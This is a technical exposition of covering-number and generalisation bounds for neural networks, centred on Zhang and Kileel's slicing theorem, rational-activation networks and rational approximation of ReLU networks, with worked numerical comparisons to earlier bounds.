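As ε goes to zero, the coefficient of log(1/ε) in any bound for general regular sets must be at least k, since a smooth k-dimensional variety has entropy dimension at least k. At the radii that matter for test error, other factors contribute more to the logarithm than the radius does. For a regular set in the cube [−1, 1]^D with D = 1,000,000, k = 91,001 and a root-mean-square radius of 0.01, which is a Euclidean radius of 10, the logarithm log(2tkD^(3/2)/ε) is 30.5. The root-mean-square radius contributes 4.6, D contributes 13.8, k contributes 11.4 and the factor of 2 contributes 0.7.

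The bound depends on k because the radius is divided among k steps. Part of the factor D^(3/2) comes from fitting cubical cells into round balls. If we measure distance by the largest coordinate difference instead, this factor drops to D, which remains because the grid still needs hyperplanes in all D directions.

Zhang and Kileel conjecture that this last factor is necessary, and that some (K, k) regular set in the unit ball has a covering number of order at least D^k. They argue heuristically that the D coordinate hyperplanes intersect V in D slices, each one dimension lower than V. If covering V takes about as many balls as covering all the slices separately, each dimension of V multiplies the covering number by D.

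The slices may lie close together, however, and for curves they must unless K grows with D. An unbranched curve that spans s dimensions contains s + 1 points that do not all lie in a plane of dimension s − 1, and a hyperplane can separate these points into any two groups. A hyperplane that puts neighbouring points along the curve on opposite sides crosses the curve at least s times, and so do all hyperplanes close to it, so s is at most K. A connected curve with K = 5 therefore lies in a five-dimensional plane whatever the value of D, and its covering number at a given radius cannot keep growing with D. The conjecture does not specify how K may depend on D, but for k = 1 it can hold only if K is allowed to grow.

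Zhang and Kileel leave open whether particular classes of regular sets have a weaker dependence on D. Images of low-degree polynomial maps are one such class. A polynomial map of degree 2 in 100 variables combines 5,151 monomials, so its image lies in a subspace of at most 5,151 dimensions, and that number can replace D even if the map has a million coordinates. This does not help at the scale of the example network, because 91,001 variables already have about four billion monomials of degree at most 2.

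For tensors of low rank, Zhang and Kileel reduce the dependence by a different method. They write each tensor of rank at most r as a small core with r entries along each side, together with one orthonormal basis per side that places the core in the large space. Good covers of the possible subspaces were already known, so they need the slicing theorem only for the cores. The term of the entropy bound that does not involve ε then depends on r and the number of sides, apart from a constant for each parameter. *Information-Theoretic Guarantees for Recovering Low-Rank Tensors from Symmetric Rank-One Measurements* (2025) relies on a covering bound for all low-rank tensors, because bounding the covering number of the symmetric ones directly appears difficult.

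### Varieties without a parametrisation

For a variety, the term log K can be of order D log d and can cancel the advantage of a small intrinsic dimension. An application to regression illustrates the problem. Koshizuka and Sato (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Physics Informed Models through Affine Variety Dimensions*, consider models that are weighted sums of P fixed functions and must approximately satisfy a known differential equation. The equation turns into polynomial equations for the weights, so the allowed weights form a variety of some dimension k. With the slicing theorem and Dudley's integral, they bound the estimation error from m examples by a constant times

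√(k log(kP)/m) + √(log(2K)/m),

plus a term for the confidence level. Without the differential equation, the corresponding rate is √(P/m).

If the differential equation is linear, the allowed weights form a linear subspace. Every slice of it is connected, so K = 1 and only the first term matters. The bound then improves on √(P/m) whenever k log(kP) is well below P. If the equations for the weights have degree d of 2 or more, the general component bound makes log K about P log(2d − 1), which is more than P. The second term alone is then larger than √(P/m), so the theorem guarantees an improvement only if we know that K is far below that bound.

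Basu and Parida (2024), in *Bounds on the realizations of zero-nonzero patterns and sign conditions of polynomials*, replace the degree of the equations with the degree of the variety, the same count of intersection points that Pardo and Sebastián use. They prove that the part of a real variety V that has the full dimension k has fewer than

2^(2k+3) (deg V)^(k+1)

connected pieces, whatever the ambient dimension. The proof reduces the count to sets of codimension one inside V, projects them onto a space of only k dimensions, and applies the classical bound of Oleinik and Petrovskii there. With this value of K, the slicing theorem gives

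log 𝒩(V, ε) ≤ k log(1/ε) + O(k log deg V + k log D).

The bound does not apply to parts of lower dimension, such as the stick of the Whitney umbrella or the isolated point (0, 0) of the curve y² = x²(x − 1). It is also useful only if deg V is small. If V is defined by D − k typical equations of degree d, then deg V = d^(D−k), so k log deg V = k(D − k) log d, which is usually larger than D log d.

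For varieties, the slicing argument allows a smaller component factor. Zhang and Kileel use one value of K for slices of every dimension, but slices of codimension k are varieties in only D − k dimensions and have at most (2d)^(D−k) points. Each later step multiplies the bound on the number of untouched pieces by 2d and the number of balls by the number of grid hyperplanes. If the grid has at least 2d hyperplanes at every step, the total is at most (k + 1)(2d)^(D−k) times the product of the grid sizes. For the unit circle, the component theorem gives at most two points on a line and six pieces in the plane, so the cover needs at most 6 + 56 · 2 = 118 balls, compared with 1,810 from the general lemma.

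Lerario and colleagues use a version of the slicing bound with a component factor of (4d)^(D−k). They ask how many samples it takes to decide whether data in the unit ball lie near some variety of dimension k and degree at most d, measuring error by the average squared distance to the variety. Covering each variety separately and applying earlier results on manifolds gives a number of samples that grows in the worst case like ε^(−(k+4)) as the tolerance ε shrinks.

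Lerario and colleagues get a better rate by covering the collection of all such varieties with a net whose points are themselves varieties. The distance between two varieties is the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that a point of either one lies from the other. The size of the net grows like a fixed power of 1/ε, and the number of samples grows only like ε^(−2) log(1/ε). The constants depend on D, k and d, but the paper does not give their values.

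A parametrisation can still improve the bound more than any of these refinements. Consider the ten-dimensional subspaces of a 20-dimensional space. Each is the row span of a 10 × 20 matrix, which has 184,756 subdeterminants of size 10 × 10. The lists of subdeterminants for all such matrices form a variety of dimension 101, defined by quadratic equations in 184,756 variables. The general lemma for varieties bounds log K by about 256,000, and Basu and Parida's theorem, with the known degree of this variety, gives about 14,900. But the subdeterminants are polynomials of degree 10 in the 200 entries of the matrix, so the lemma for images gives 200 · log 20, or about 600. At ε = 0.01, the other term of the slicing bound is about 2,800 for the part of the variety in the unit ball, and only the parametrisation gives a bound on log K below that. A network's outputs on a fixed sample always have a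 parametrisation, because they are functions of its weights.

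## Networks with rational activations

A rational function is a ratio of two polynomials, such as z/(1 + z²), and its degree is the larger of the two polynomials' degrees. A rational network uses rational functions as activations instead of ReLUs. To apply the slicing theorem, we need only a dimension and a value of K, and for rational networks we get both by counting variables and degrees.

Zhang and Kileel write the network as

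f(x) = ρ_L(A_L ρ_{L−1}( … ρ₁(A₁x + b₁) … ) + b_L),

with an activation after the last layer as well. They assume that this last activation takes values only between −t and t, as 2tz/(1 + z²) does.

### Outputs as functions of the weights

Once we fix a sample of m inputs, the inputs are constants and the weights are the variables. Take the activation 1/(1 + z²) and the input x = 2. A first-layer unit with weight a and added constant b outputs 1/(1 + (2a + b)²), whose denominator has degree 2 in a and b. A second-layer unit that combines two of these receives

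c₁/(1 + (2a₁ + b₁)²) + c₂/(1 + (2a₂ + b₂)²) + c₃.

Over a common denominator, the input to the activation is N/Q, where N has degree 5 and Q has degree 4. The activation turns it into Q²/(Q² + N²), a ratio of polynomials of degree at most 10.

Each output of a rational network on a sample input is a rational function of the network's P weights. The evaluation set F(X) is therefore the image of a rational map from P variables to D = m·d_L coordinates, where d_L is the number of outputs. The map is undefined at weights that make some denominator zero on a sample input, so the class excludes those weights.

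Let s be the degree of the activations, d_i the number of units in layer i, and Δ_i a bound on the degree of that layer's outputs. The first layer applies an activation of degree s to a polynomial of degree 1, so Δ₁ = s. A unit in layer i + 1 adds up d_i fractions of degree Δ_i, each multiplied by a weight. The common denominator has degree at most d_iΔ_i, and the numerator can have one degree more because of the new weights. The activation multiplies the degree by s, so

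Δ_{i+1} = s(1 + d_iΔ_i).

For three layers of width 10 and s = 3, this gives 3, then 3(1 + 30) = 93, then 3(1 + 930) = 2,793. In general, Δ_L is a sum of L terms, each at least twice the one before if the hidden layers have at least two units. The sum is therefore at most twice its last term:

Δ_L ≤ 2 s^L d₁d₂⋯d_{L−1}.

This formula gives 5,400 for the three layers and about 1.2 × 10^23 for a rational version of the example network with s = 3.

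The width enters the recursion because each unit has its own denominator. If the activations were polynomials of degree 3, there would be no denominators to combine, and the recursion would be Δ_{i+1} = s(1 + Δ_i). The degree for the example network would be only 88,572.

### The entropy bound

A degree of 10^23 looks hopeless, but only its logarithm enters the entropy, and the natural logarithm of 1.2 × 10^23 is about 53. The lemma for images of rational maps gives K = (2DΔ_L + 1)^(P+1), so the degree adds about 53 to the entropy for each weight. Substituting this K and D = m·d_L into the slicing theorem gives

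log 𝒩(F(X), ε) ≤ P log(t/ε) + (P + 1) log(c P (m d_L)^(5/2) s^L d₁⋯d_{L−1})

for an absolute constant c and every sample of m inputs. In the last logarithm, the slicing theorem contributes the factors P and (m d_L)^(3/2), and the common denominator of all the outputs contributes another m d_L.

Zhang and Kileel's printed theorem has 𝒩 on the left instead of log 𝒩. This must be a slip, because covering a P-dimensional cube takes about (1/ε)^P balls and the printed inequality would allow only about P log(1/ε). The slicing theorem bounds the logarithm, and the proof of their next corollary uses the logarithmic bound.

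For the example network, with a million inputs, outputs between −1 and 1, and a root-mean-square radius of 0.01, the bound is about 98 per weight, or 8.9 million in total. The degree contributes 53 of the 98, the rest of log K 14.5, and the other term of the slicing theorem 30.5.

### The resulting gap

Dudley's integral turns the entropy bound into a bound on the Rademacher complexity. If the range and slope of the loss and the output bound t are constants, Zhang and Kileel find that it is at most of order

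√(P L log(sW)/m),

and the generalisation gap has the same order. The simplification assumes that log m and log d_L are at most of order L log(sW). They argue that this is a mild condition. For ten layers of width 10 with s = 3, log m exceeds 2L log(sW) only when m is above 30^20, or about 3.5 × 10^29 examples.

The assumption holds easily for the example network, but the simplified formula leaves out a large part of log A. In the earlier notation, where log N(τ) ≤ P log(A/τ), the full bound gives log A ≈ 94 at a million examples, while the simplified formula L log(sW) gives 57 and the rougher L log W used earlier gives 46. With log A = 94 and a loss of slope 1, the entropy integral bounds the gap by 35, and a single net at radius 0.001 bounds it by 8.6. The entropy integral bound falls below 1 at about 1.4 billion examples, and the single-net bound at about 80 million.

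For cross-entropy, whose range grows with the outputs, the bound on the complexity has an extra factor of t + log d_L.

### What the theorem does not assume

The theorem holds for weights and inputs of any size, and the activations need not be Lipschitz. With the activation 1/(1 + z²), a unit with a large enough weight produces an arbitrarily narrow spike around any chosen input. When the weights are unlimited, these spikes, like the steep ramps, have no finite cover at small radii in the maximum distance. On m fixed inputs, however, the spikes are still values of a rational map of known degree, which is the only condition the slicing theorem requires.

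Like the slicing theorem, bounds based on the pseudo-dimension need no limit on the weights. The outputs must still be bounded, and the bound on the gap also requires a loss with bounded slope.

### Convolutional layers and trainable activations

A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position of an image. If layer i has c_i channels (separate images of unit outputs) and the kernels are q × q, each unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of q²c_i outputs. The degree recursion therefore holds with q²c_i in place of d_i, and s^L q^(2(L−1)) c₁⋯c_{L−1} replaces s^L d₁⋯d_{L−1} in the entropy bound.

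The number of positions in the image has little effect on the bound for a convolutional layer. A layer with 100 input and 100 output channels, 3 × 3 kernels and images of 32 × 32 positions has 90,000 kernel weights, while a fully connected layer between the same units would have about 10 billion. The degree grows by a factor of 900s per convolutional layer, compared with 102,400s per fully connected layer.

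Rational activations can also be trainable, which means that training adjusts the coefficients of the polynomials along with the weights. Each coefficient multiplies a term of the numerator or denominator and so raises its degree by one:

Δ₁ = s + 1,  Δ_{i+1} = s(1 + d_iΔ_i) + 1.

For three layers of width 10 and s = 3, the degrees are 4, 124 and 3,724, each 4/3 of the corresponding earlier value. The extra factor of 1 + 1/s adds only 0.29 to the logarithm. If each layer of the example network shares one trainable activation, the eight coefficients per layer raise P from 91,001 to 91,081. Making the activations trainable therefore barely increases the bound.

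### Rational networks in practice

Work such as *Rational neural networks* (Boullé, Nakatsukasa and Townsend, 2020) made trainable rational activations a practical option. The paper uses activations with a numerator of degree 3 and a denominator of degree 2, with seven coefficients per layer. Training starts from the best approximation of this type to the ReLU, because a poor initialization can put a pole (a zero of the denominator) on the real line and make the outputs explode.

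One experiment compared four activation functions by fitting networks with four layers of 50 units to a solution of the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water. The ReLU network had 8,000 parameters and a mean squared error of 1.9 × 10^−4, while the rational network had 8,035 parameters and an error of 1.2 × 10^−7. The error was 3.3 × 10^−6 with sine activations and 3.6 × 10^−5 with cubic polynomials. The results were less clear for a network that generated images of handwritten digits. The rational version produced a broader range of features, but all its images of the digit 1 were identical.

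Later work has applied the same activations to other problems with smooth solutions. *Data-driven discovery of Green's functions* (2022) uses them to learn how a system governed by a linear differential equation responds to a point source. *Rational Neural Network Controllers* (2023) notes that the coefficients of a rational activation multiply the weights and biases, which makes some parameters redundant, and proposes keeping only the coefficients as parameters.

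Tang and Townsend (2026), in *Rational Neural Networks have Expressivity Advantages*, tested larger models, changing only the activation function. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, an eight-layer convolutional network reached 84.9% accuracy with rational activations and 82.2% with the best fixed activation. With a stronger training recipe, the accuracies were 92.6% and 92.2%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder image set, the difference for three transformer models ranged from a gain of 0.9 points to a loss of 0.1. Training those models with rational activations took 6 to 13% longer than with GELU, a common smooth activation.

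In reinforcement learning from recorded data, rational activations matched or beat the best fixed activation in five of six settings. On a simulated running task, a rational network with 78,047 parameters scored 92.5, against 91.0 for a GELU network with 627,087. On a walking task, the larger GELU network did better, scoring 66.5 against 60.0. All these experiments ran on one laptop graphics card, so they don't show how rational activations behave in large language models.

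Tang and Townsend also prove that rational networks can need exponentially fewer parameters than networks with GELU or similar activations. One hard case is the function η²/(x² + η²), a bump of height 1 whose curvature at the top is 2/η². A GELU network with bounded weights needs many parameters to bend so sharply. But in a trained network they examined, the inputs mostly fell where the learned activations were smooth and changed slowly, so the gains on images probably come from something other than the sharp features in the theorem.

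Networks with rational activations remain difficult to train. *Balancing Expressivity and Robustness* (2025) reports that unconstrained rational activations exploded during training in several robot-manipulation tasks. A constrained version, combined with periodic parameter resets, performed significantly better than ReLU. Normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside a network, also tend to cause problems. In one of Tang and Townsend's four-layer networks, adding them reduced accuracy from 90.6% to 88.1%.

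The usual way to avoid poles is to put an absolute value in the denominator, as in 1 + |b₁z + b₂z²|, and Tang and Townsend's activations also use absolute values for this purpose. Such an activation is only piecewise rational, so Zhang and Kileel's theorem does not apply to it as stated. One would first have to count the pieces, as in the argument for ReLU networks.

### Comparison with an older bound

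Zhang and Kileel know of no earlier result in exactly their setting. To judge their bound, they compare it with a theorem in Anthony and Bartlett's textbook, which bounds the VC dimension of functions that a program can compute with b arithmetic operations and comparisons by a multiple of Pb. For L layers of width W, both P and b are of order LW², so the theorem gives a bound on the gap of order LW²/√m. Zhang and Kileel's bound is of order LW√(log W)/√m. For the example network, the numerator is 100,000 in the older bound and about 2,100 in theirs. They acknowledge that the settings differ, since the older bound concerns classifiers with two possible outputs.

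The older method can do much better than this, however. The operation count comes from a theorem of Goldberg and Jerrum (1995), in *Bounding the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Concept Classes Parameterized by Real Numbers*, whose main ingredient is degree. If a formula with S polynomial equations or inequalities of degree at most q decides the label, the VC dimension is at most

2P log₂(8eqS).

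The proof bounds the number of sign patterns with Warren's theorem. *Generalization Bounds for Data-Driven Numerical Linear Algebra* (Bartlett, Indyk and Wagner, 2022) explains that the cruder bound follows because each arithmetic operation can at most double the degree, so b operations give a degree of at most 2^b, whose logarithm is b. Many computations stay far below this limit. For example, multiplying a vector q times by an n × n matrix takes about n²q operations, but the entries of the result have degree only q + 1.

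The degree of a rational network's output is also far below the maximum that its number of operations allows. The example network needs nearly 200,000 operations per input, but its output has degree about 2^77. The output p/r exceeds a height h exactly when the polynomial (p − hr)r is positive, and this polynomial has degree at most 2Δ_L. Goldberg and Jerrum's theorem therefore bounds the pseudo-dimension by 2P log₂(16eΔ_L), or about 15 million. *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations* replaces the 8e in the theorem by 4e, which lowers the bound by only 2P.

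Since log Δ_L is of order L log(sW), the pseudo-dimension is of order PL log(sW). By Haussler's theorem and Dudley's integral, the gap is then of order √(PL log(sW)/m), the same order that Zhang and Kileel obtain. The factor of 47 in their comparison comes from using the operation count. They describe the improvement for convolutional networks as even greater because b far exceeds P, but counting degrees instead of operations removes that advantage too.

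The older method has better constants. For the error rate of a two-class version of the example network, counting sign patterns directly and applying Sutherland's bound guarantees an expected gap below 1 with about 11 million examples, while the single-net version of the slicing bound requires 80 million.

Counting signs also produces a cover directly, without the pseudo-dimension. The earlier records of which heights each network exceeds at each sample input, with heights at intervals of ε between −t and t, now depend on the signs of about 2tm/ε polynomials of degree at most 2Δ_L in P variables. Warren's theorem limits the number of records, which gives an entropy of at most

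P log(8e t m Δ_L/(εP)) + log 2.

The coefficient of log(1/ε) is P, as in the slicing bound. For the example network at ε = 0.01 and a million examples, the entropy is at most 5.8 million, compared with 8.9 million from slicing. The argument also works if we clip the outputs to the interval from −t to t, so the last activation need not be bounded. For rational networks, the slicing theorem gives a short proof of the right rate, but the sign-pattern bounds available since 1968 give the same rate with smaller constants.

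## Carrying the bound to ReLU networks by approximation

The slicing bound for rational networks depends on their outputs on a fixed sample being rational functions of the weights. ReLU network outputs are not rational functions of the weights, because the polynomial that describes them changes whenever a unit switches on or off. Zhang and Kileel therefore replace every ReLU with a rational function that closely approximates it. They cover the resulting rational network and show that the ReLU network is close enough to it for the bound to carry over.

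### Covering one class through another

Let F and G be classes of real-valued functions, and suppose that for every f in F some g in G differs from it by at most δ at every allowed input. On a sample X of m inputs, the output vectors of f and g are then within Euclidean distance δ√m of each other. If balls of radius ε cover G(X), the set of output vectors of G on X, then balls with the same centers and radius ε + δ√m cover F(X).

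The centres of these balls lie in G(X) and usually outside F(X). As with any cover of this kind, doubling the radius lets us move the centres inside:

𝒩(F(X), 2ε + 2δ√m) ≤ 𝒩(G(X), ε).

Rounding the weights was an example of this principle, with the finite set of rounded networks as G. In general, G can be infinite and need not contain any member of F. It can even be more complicated than F, as long as we know how to cover it.

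For a bound on the generalisation gap, we can skip the cover of F altogether. For each list of random signs, take the function in F whose losses line up best with the signs, and replace it with its neighbour in G. If the loss has slope at most λ, each loss changes by at most λδ, and so does their average. Hence

Rad_S(F) ≤ λδ + Rad_S(G).

Zhang and Kileel choose δ so that λδ is of order 1/√m. Bounds based on Rademacher complexity are never of smaller order than that, so the replacement does not increase the order of the bound. The class G then depends on the number of examples but not on the examples themselves, so it is still fixed before anyone looks at the data.

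### Rational and polynomial approximations of the ReLU

Since max(x, 0) = (x + |x|)/2, approximating |x| with error e approximates the ReLU with error e/2. *Rational approximation of the absolute value function from measurements* (Gosea and Antoulas, 2020) traces the problem of approximating |x| to 1908, when de la Vallée-Poussin asked how well polynomials can do so on [−1, 1]. Bernstein showed that the smallest possible error for a polynomial of degree n is about β/n, where β is a constant between 0.278 and 0.286.

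For the ReLU, the error of the best polynomial of degree n is therefore about 0.14/n. An error of 0.01 requires degree 14, and an error of 10^−6 requires degree 140,000. The error falls this slowly because the ReLU has a corner at zero, and a degree-n polynomial that stays close to it needs a distance of order 1/n to change its slope from 0 to 1.

Rational functions can turn much more sharply, because their denominators can be nearly zero close to the corner. In 1964 Donald Newman gave an explicit example. Let a = e^(−1/√n) and

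p(x) = (x + a)(x + a²) ⋯ (x + a^(n−1)),  R(x) = x · (p(x) − p(−x)) / (p(x) + p(−x)).

For positive x, each factor of p(−x) is smaller in absolute value than the matching factor of p(x). This makes p(−x) so much smaller than p(x) that the fraction is close to 1, and R(x) is close to x. For negative x, the fraction is close to −1, and R(x) is close to −x. The points a, a², a³, ... cluster near zero, which keeps the approximation accurate until |x| is about e^(−√n). Below that, the error is small because |x| is small. Newman proved that the error is at most 3e^(−√n) on the whole interval. With n = 25, the points run from 0.82 down to 0.008, and the error for the ReLU is at most about 0.01. The denominator is zero only at imaginary values of x, so R has no poles on the real line.

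The best rational approximation to |x| of degree n has an even smaller error, asymptotically 8e^(−π√n). This also follows from a more general theorem in Stahl's *Best uniform rational approximation of x^α on [0,1]*, with α = ½ and x replaced by x².

Zhang and Kileel use a third construction, which comes from Boullé and colleagues. It starts from rational functions that Yegor Zolotarev found in the 1870s, which best approximate the sign function on [−1, 1] outside a gap from −ℓ to ℓ. Multiplying one of these functions by x gives an approximation of |x|. The error is at most ℓ inside the gap. Outside, it falls exponentially with the degree n, but more slowly for narrower gaps. Boullé and colleagues choose ℓ to make the two errors equal, which gives an error of at most 4e^(−π√(n/2)).

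Composing suitable Zolotarev functions gives another Zolotarev function, whose degree is the product of theirs. A chain of j functions of degree 3 therefore has degree 3^j. Each function in the chain moves positive values closer to 1 and negative values closer to −1. A chain of degree 81 has 28 coefficients, while a general function of that degree needs 163. Having fewer coefficients makes such a network easier to build, but the entropy bound depends only on the degree.

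To work on an interval [−t, t], we stretch the function for [−1, 1], which multiplies the error by t. For any ε below t, the result is a rational function within ε of the ReLU on [−t, t], with a denominator of degree at most

(6/π²) log²(4t/ε)

and a numerator of at most one degree more. The table shows the degree that each method needs on [−1, 1].

| Approximation of the ReLU | Degree for error 0.01 | Degree for error 10^−6 |
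|---|---|---|
| Best polynomial | 14 | 140,000 |
| Newman's rational function | 26 | 203 |
| Composed Zolotarev functions, by the formula | 22 | 140 |
| Best rational function | 4 | 24 |

The formula gives six times the degree of the best rational function. The construction contributes a factor of 2, and rounding the degree up to a power of three contributes a factor of up to 3. At an error of 0.01, polynomials need a lower degree than the formula gives for rational functions, but deep networks require much smaller errors.

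### How errors pass through the layers

A ReLU network applies its activation to the outputs of earlier layers, so an approximation must be accurate on an interval that contains every value it can receive. Zhang and Kileel assume inputs between −1 and 1 and limit the row sums of the weights. For each unit in layer i, the absolute values of its weights and its added constant sum to at most ω_i, with ω_i at least 2. A unit in the first layer then receives a number of absolute value at most ω₁, a unit in the second at most ω₁ω₂, and a unit in layer i at most

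t_i = ω₁ω₂⋯ω_i.

The approximation in layer i must therefore be good on [−t_i, t_i]. The values in the rational network must also stay inside these intervals, because the approximation has no guarantee outside them. Zhang and Kileel ensure this by shrinking each rational function very slightly, so that it maps [−t_i, t_i] into itself. Their lemma states that its values lie between 0 and t_i, but the construction only guarantees values between −t_i and t_i, because the approximation can dip just below zero. The weaker bound is enough for the argument.

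Let δ_i be the largest difference between the two networks after layer i, and let ε_i be the error of the rational activation in that layer. Two effects contribute to δ_i. The numbers entering the layer already differ by up to δ_{i−1}, and the weighted sum can enlarge this to ω_iδ_{i−1}. The ReLU has slope at most 1, so it doesn't enlarge the difference further. Replacing the ReLU with the rational function then adds at most ε_i. Hence

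δ_i ≤ ε_i + ω_i δ_{i−1}.

Zhang and Kileel set ε₁ = ε and ε_i = δ_{i−1} for each later layer, so its activation can add as much error as the previous layers have passed on. The error then grows by a factor of at most 1 + ω_i per layer.

We can work this out for the example network with weights of at most 1. A unit has 100 weights and one added constant, so every ω_i is 101. Nine layers have activations, and the output layer only takes a weighted sum. The final error is therefore at most

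101 · 102⁸ · ε ≈ 1.2 × 10^18 · ε.

For a final error of 0.001 with a million examples and a loss of slope 1, ε must be about 8 × 10^−22. In the first layer, the rational function must match the ReLU to this accuracy on the interval from −101 to 101. In the ninth layer, an error of 10^−7 is enough, but the interval extends to 10^18. Relative to the size of the interval, the required accuracy is between 10^−23 and 10^−25 in every layer.

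The formula gives a degree of about 1,800 for the first activation and 2,100 for each of the others. (A composition of six Zolotarev functions, with degree 729, would be enough for every activation.) Computers could not evaluate such a network in ordinary arithmetic, but the proof only needs it to exist. The choice of the ε_i also matters little, because making one of them ten times smaller raises the logarithm of its activation's degree by less than 0.1.

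*Neural networks and rational functions* (Telgarsky, 2017) had already replaced ReLUs layer by layer in this way, assuming that all row sums are at most 1. The weighted sums then do not enlarge errors, so the errors of the layers simply add up.

### The degree of the approximating network

The approximating network is a rational network, so the degree recursion of the previous section applies. If Δ_i is the degree bound for the activation in layer i, the degree of the output in the weights is at most

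θ = (1 + W)^(L−1) · (1 + Δ₁)(1 + Δ₂)⋯(1 + Δ_{L−1}).

The factors of 1 + W come from putting the outputs of a layer over a common denominator, and the other factors come from the activations. For the example network, the factors of 1 + W add 41.5 to log θ and the activation factors add 69, which gives a degree of about 10^48. The degree is about 10^23 for a rational version of the same network with activations of degree 3.

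Such large degrees are unavoidable when a single rational function approximates a deep network. Telgarsky proves this for the degree in the input, using a function that rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second half. Two ReLUs can compute this function, and composing it with itself j times gives a zigzag that crosses the height ½ exactly 2^j times. A ratio of polynomials p/q equals ½ only where 2p − q is zero, and by Descartes' rule of signs a polynomial in one variable has no more positive zeros than it has terms. A rational function with at most 2^(j−2) terms in total therefore cannot follow most of the zigzag's oscillations. Telgarsky proves that its average error on [0, 1] is at least 1/64, although a ReLU network with 2j layers of at most two units computes the zigzag exactly.

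### The theorem for ReLU networks

Adding up the pieces gives Zhang and Kileel's bound. Suppose that all layers have width W and row-sum limit ω, and that the range and slope of the loss are constants. For every sample with inputs between −1 and 1, the Rademacher complexity is then at most a constant times

√(P/m) · √(L log ω + L log W + log m + L log log(ω^L √m)).

The first term under the second root comes from the outputs, which can be as large as ω^L. The second term comes from the common denominators, and the last from the degrees of the activations. The degree of an activation is roughly the square of log(ω^L √m), so its logarithm involves a logarithm of a logarithm.

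If log m is at most of order L log(WL), the expression simplifies. Since P is about W²L, the gap is at most of order

WL √(log(WLω)/m).

One step of the paper's proof needs more care. The rational networks of the previous section had a bounded last activation, so all their outputs lay in a cube. Here the outputs are bounded only because the weights are, and bounded weights produce only part of the image of the rational map. Part of a regular set can have more connected pieces than the whole, so the old value of K does not automatically apply. We can instead cover the part of the full image that lies in a ball large enough to contain all the outputs that bounded weights produce. As with polynomial images, one extra variable describes the ball. This changes only the constants, adding about 8 per weight to the entropy of the example network, which is not included in the figures below.

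With a million examples and a root-mean-square radius of 0.01, the entropy of the approximating class is at most about 202 per weight, or 18 million in total. The bound was 98 per weight for networks with activations of degree 3 and outputs between −1 and 1. If the bound for the approximating class is written as log N(τ) ≤ P log(A/τ), log A is about 197, while the simplified formula L log(WLω) gives 115.

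With these numbers, Dudley's integral bounds the gap by 51, and a single net at radius 0.001 bounds it by about 12. The single-net bound falls below 1 at about 160 million examples, and the integral bound at about 2.8 billion. Replacing the ReLUs with rational functions adds an error of only 0.002 to the gap. Making that error a million times smaller would raise log A only from 197 to about 201.

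### Polynomials in place of rational functions

The same proof works with polynomial activations, but the bound is much worse. Polynomials have no denominators, so the factors of 1 + W disappear from the degree. The logarithm of the degree is then about the sum of the logarithms of the activations' degrees. But a polynomial needs a degree of about 0.14 t_i/ε_i to approximate the ReLU in layer i. In the example network, this is between 10^22 and 10^24 per layer, and the degree of the whole network is about 10^216. The table compares the resulting entropy bounds at a million examples and a root-mean-square radius of 0.01.

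| Contribution to the entropy, per weight | Rational activations | Polynomial activations |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees of the nine activations | 69 | 497 |
| Common denominators | 42 | 0 |
| Range of the outputs | 46 | 46 |
| Radius | 5 | 5 |
| Parameter count, sample size and constants | 40 | 27 |
| Total | 202 | 575 |

In general, polynomial activations add a term of order PL log(1/ε) to the entropy, and rational activations add one of order PL log log(1/ε). The accuracy ε must shrink like ω^(−L) to offset the growth of errors from layer to layer. For polynomials, the term therefore contains L² log ω for each parameter, and the bound on the gap is larger by a factor of order √L. With 100 layers of the same width, the totals per weight would be about 2,100 for rational activations and 47,000 for polynomials.

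Polynomials also give a worse bound at very small radii. Covering the ReLU networks at radius ε requires an approximation error that shrinks with ε. With polynomials, each of the L − 1 activation layers then adds P log(1/ε) to the bound, and the slicing theorem adds another P log(1/ε), so the bound on the entropy dimension would be PL. With rational functions, the activations add only a term that grows like log log(1/ε), which lowers the bound on the entropy dimension to P, as in the earlier argument from activation patterns.

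### Why the bound matches earlier results

The rational networks in this proof form a much richer class than the ReLU networks they approximate. The bound has to hold for every activation of the given degree, including ones that swing up and down 2,000 times. Zhang and Kileel remark that one might not expect this approach to compete with the best results for ReLU networks.

The entropy depends on the degree only through its logarithm. An activation of degree 2,100 adds 7.7 to the entropy per weight, and the common denominator of 100 units already adds 4.6. Bartlett and colleagues' lower bound on the VC dimension also rules out an entropy of much lower order for ReLU networks with unrestricted weights.

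For two-class problems, Bartlett and colleagues' upper bound on the VC dimension gives a gap of order √(PL log P/m). Zhang and Kileel's bound has the same order when ω is constant or grows like a fixed power of P, because P is about W²L, log(WL) is of the same order as log P, and the bound depends on ω only through log ω. However, the constants in Zhang and Kileel's bound are much worse. Counting activation patterns guaranteed an expected gap below 1 for the example network at about 14 million examples, while the single-net bound needs more than ten times as many.

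Zhang and Kileel compare their theorem for continuous losses with the bound in Long and Sedghi's *Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks* (2019), which they regard as the state of the art for ReLU networks. The bound depends on the number of parameters, the training loss, the slope of the loss and the distance between the trained weights and their initial values. *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) restates the setting for a network with L layers. Each initial layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 1 + ν. The difference between the trained and initial versions of layer i stretches them by a factor of at most β_i, and the β_i sum to at most β. The trained layers together then stretch distances by at most the product of the factors 1 + ν + β_i. The logarithm of this product is at most νL + β, because log(1 + u) ≤ u.

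Long and Sedghi's bound grows roughly as the square root of the product of the number of parameters and this logarithm. If each layer can stretch distances by a factor of ω, the logarithm is L log ω, and the gap is of order √(PL log ω/m). Zhang and Kileel's bound has the same order if ω is at least of order W and log L is at most of order log W. The condition on ω holds for the example network because its matrix entries can be as large as 1, so row sums can reach W.

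For smaller ω, Long and Sedghi's bound is better, because the common denominators in the rational approximation add PL log W to Zhang and Kileel's bound however small the weights are. Long and Sedghi's bound is also smaller when training moves the weights only a little, and they note that there are theoretical reasons to expect the distance from initialisation to shrink as the number of parameters grows. Zhang and Kileel's bound doesn't benefit from a short distance, because ω limits the weights themselves. However, the proof of Long and Sedghi's bound uses an asymptotic result of Evarist Giné and Armelle Guillou and leaves the constant unspecified, so we cannot calculate the bound for the example network.

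### Limits on the weights and inputs

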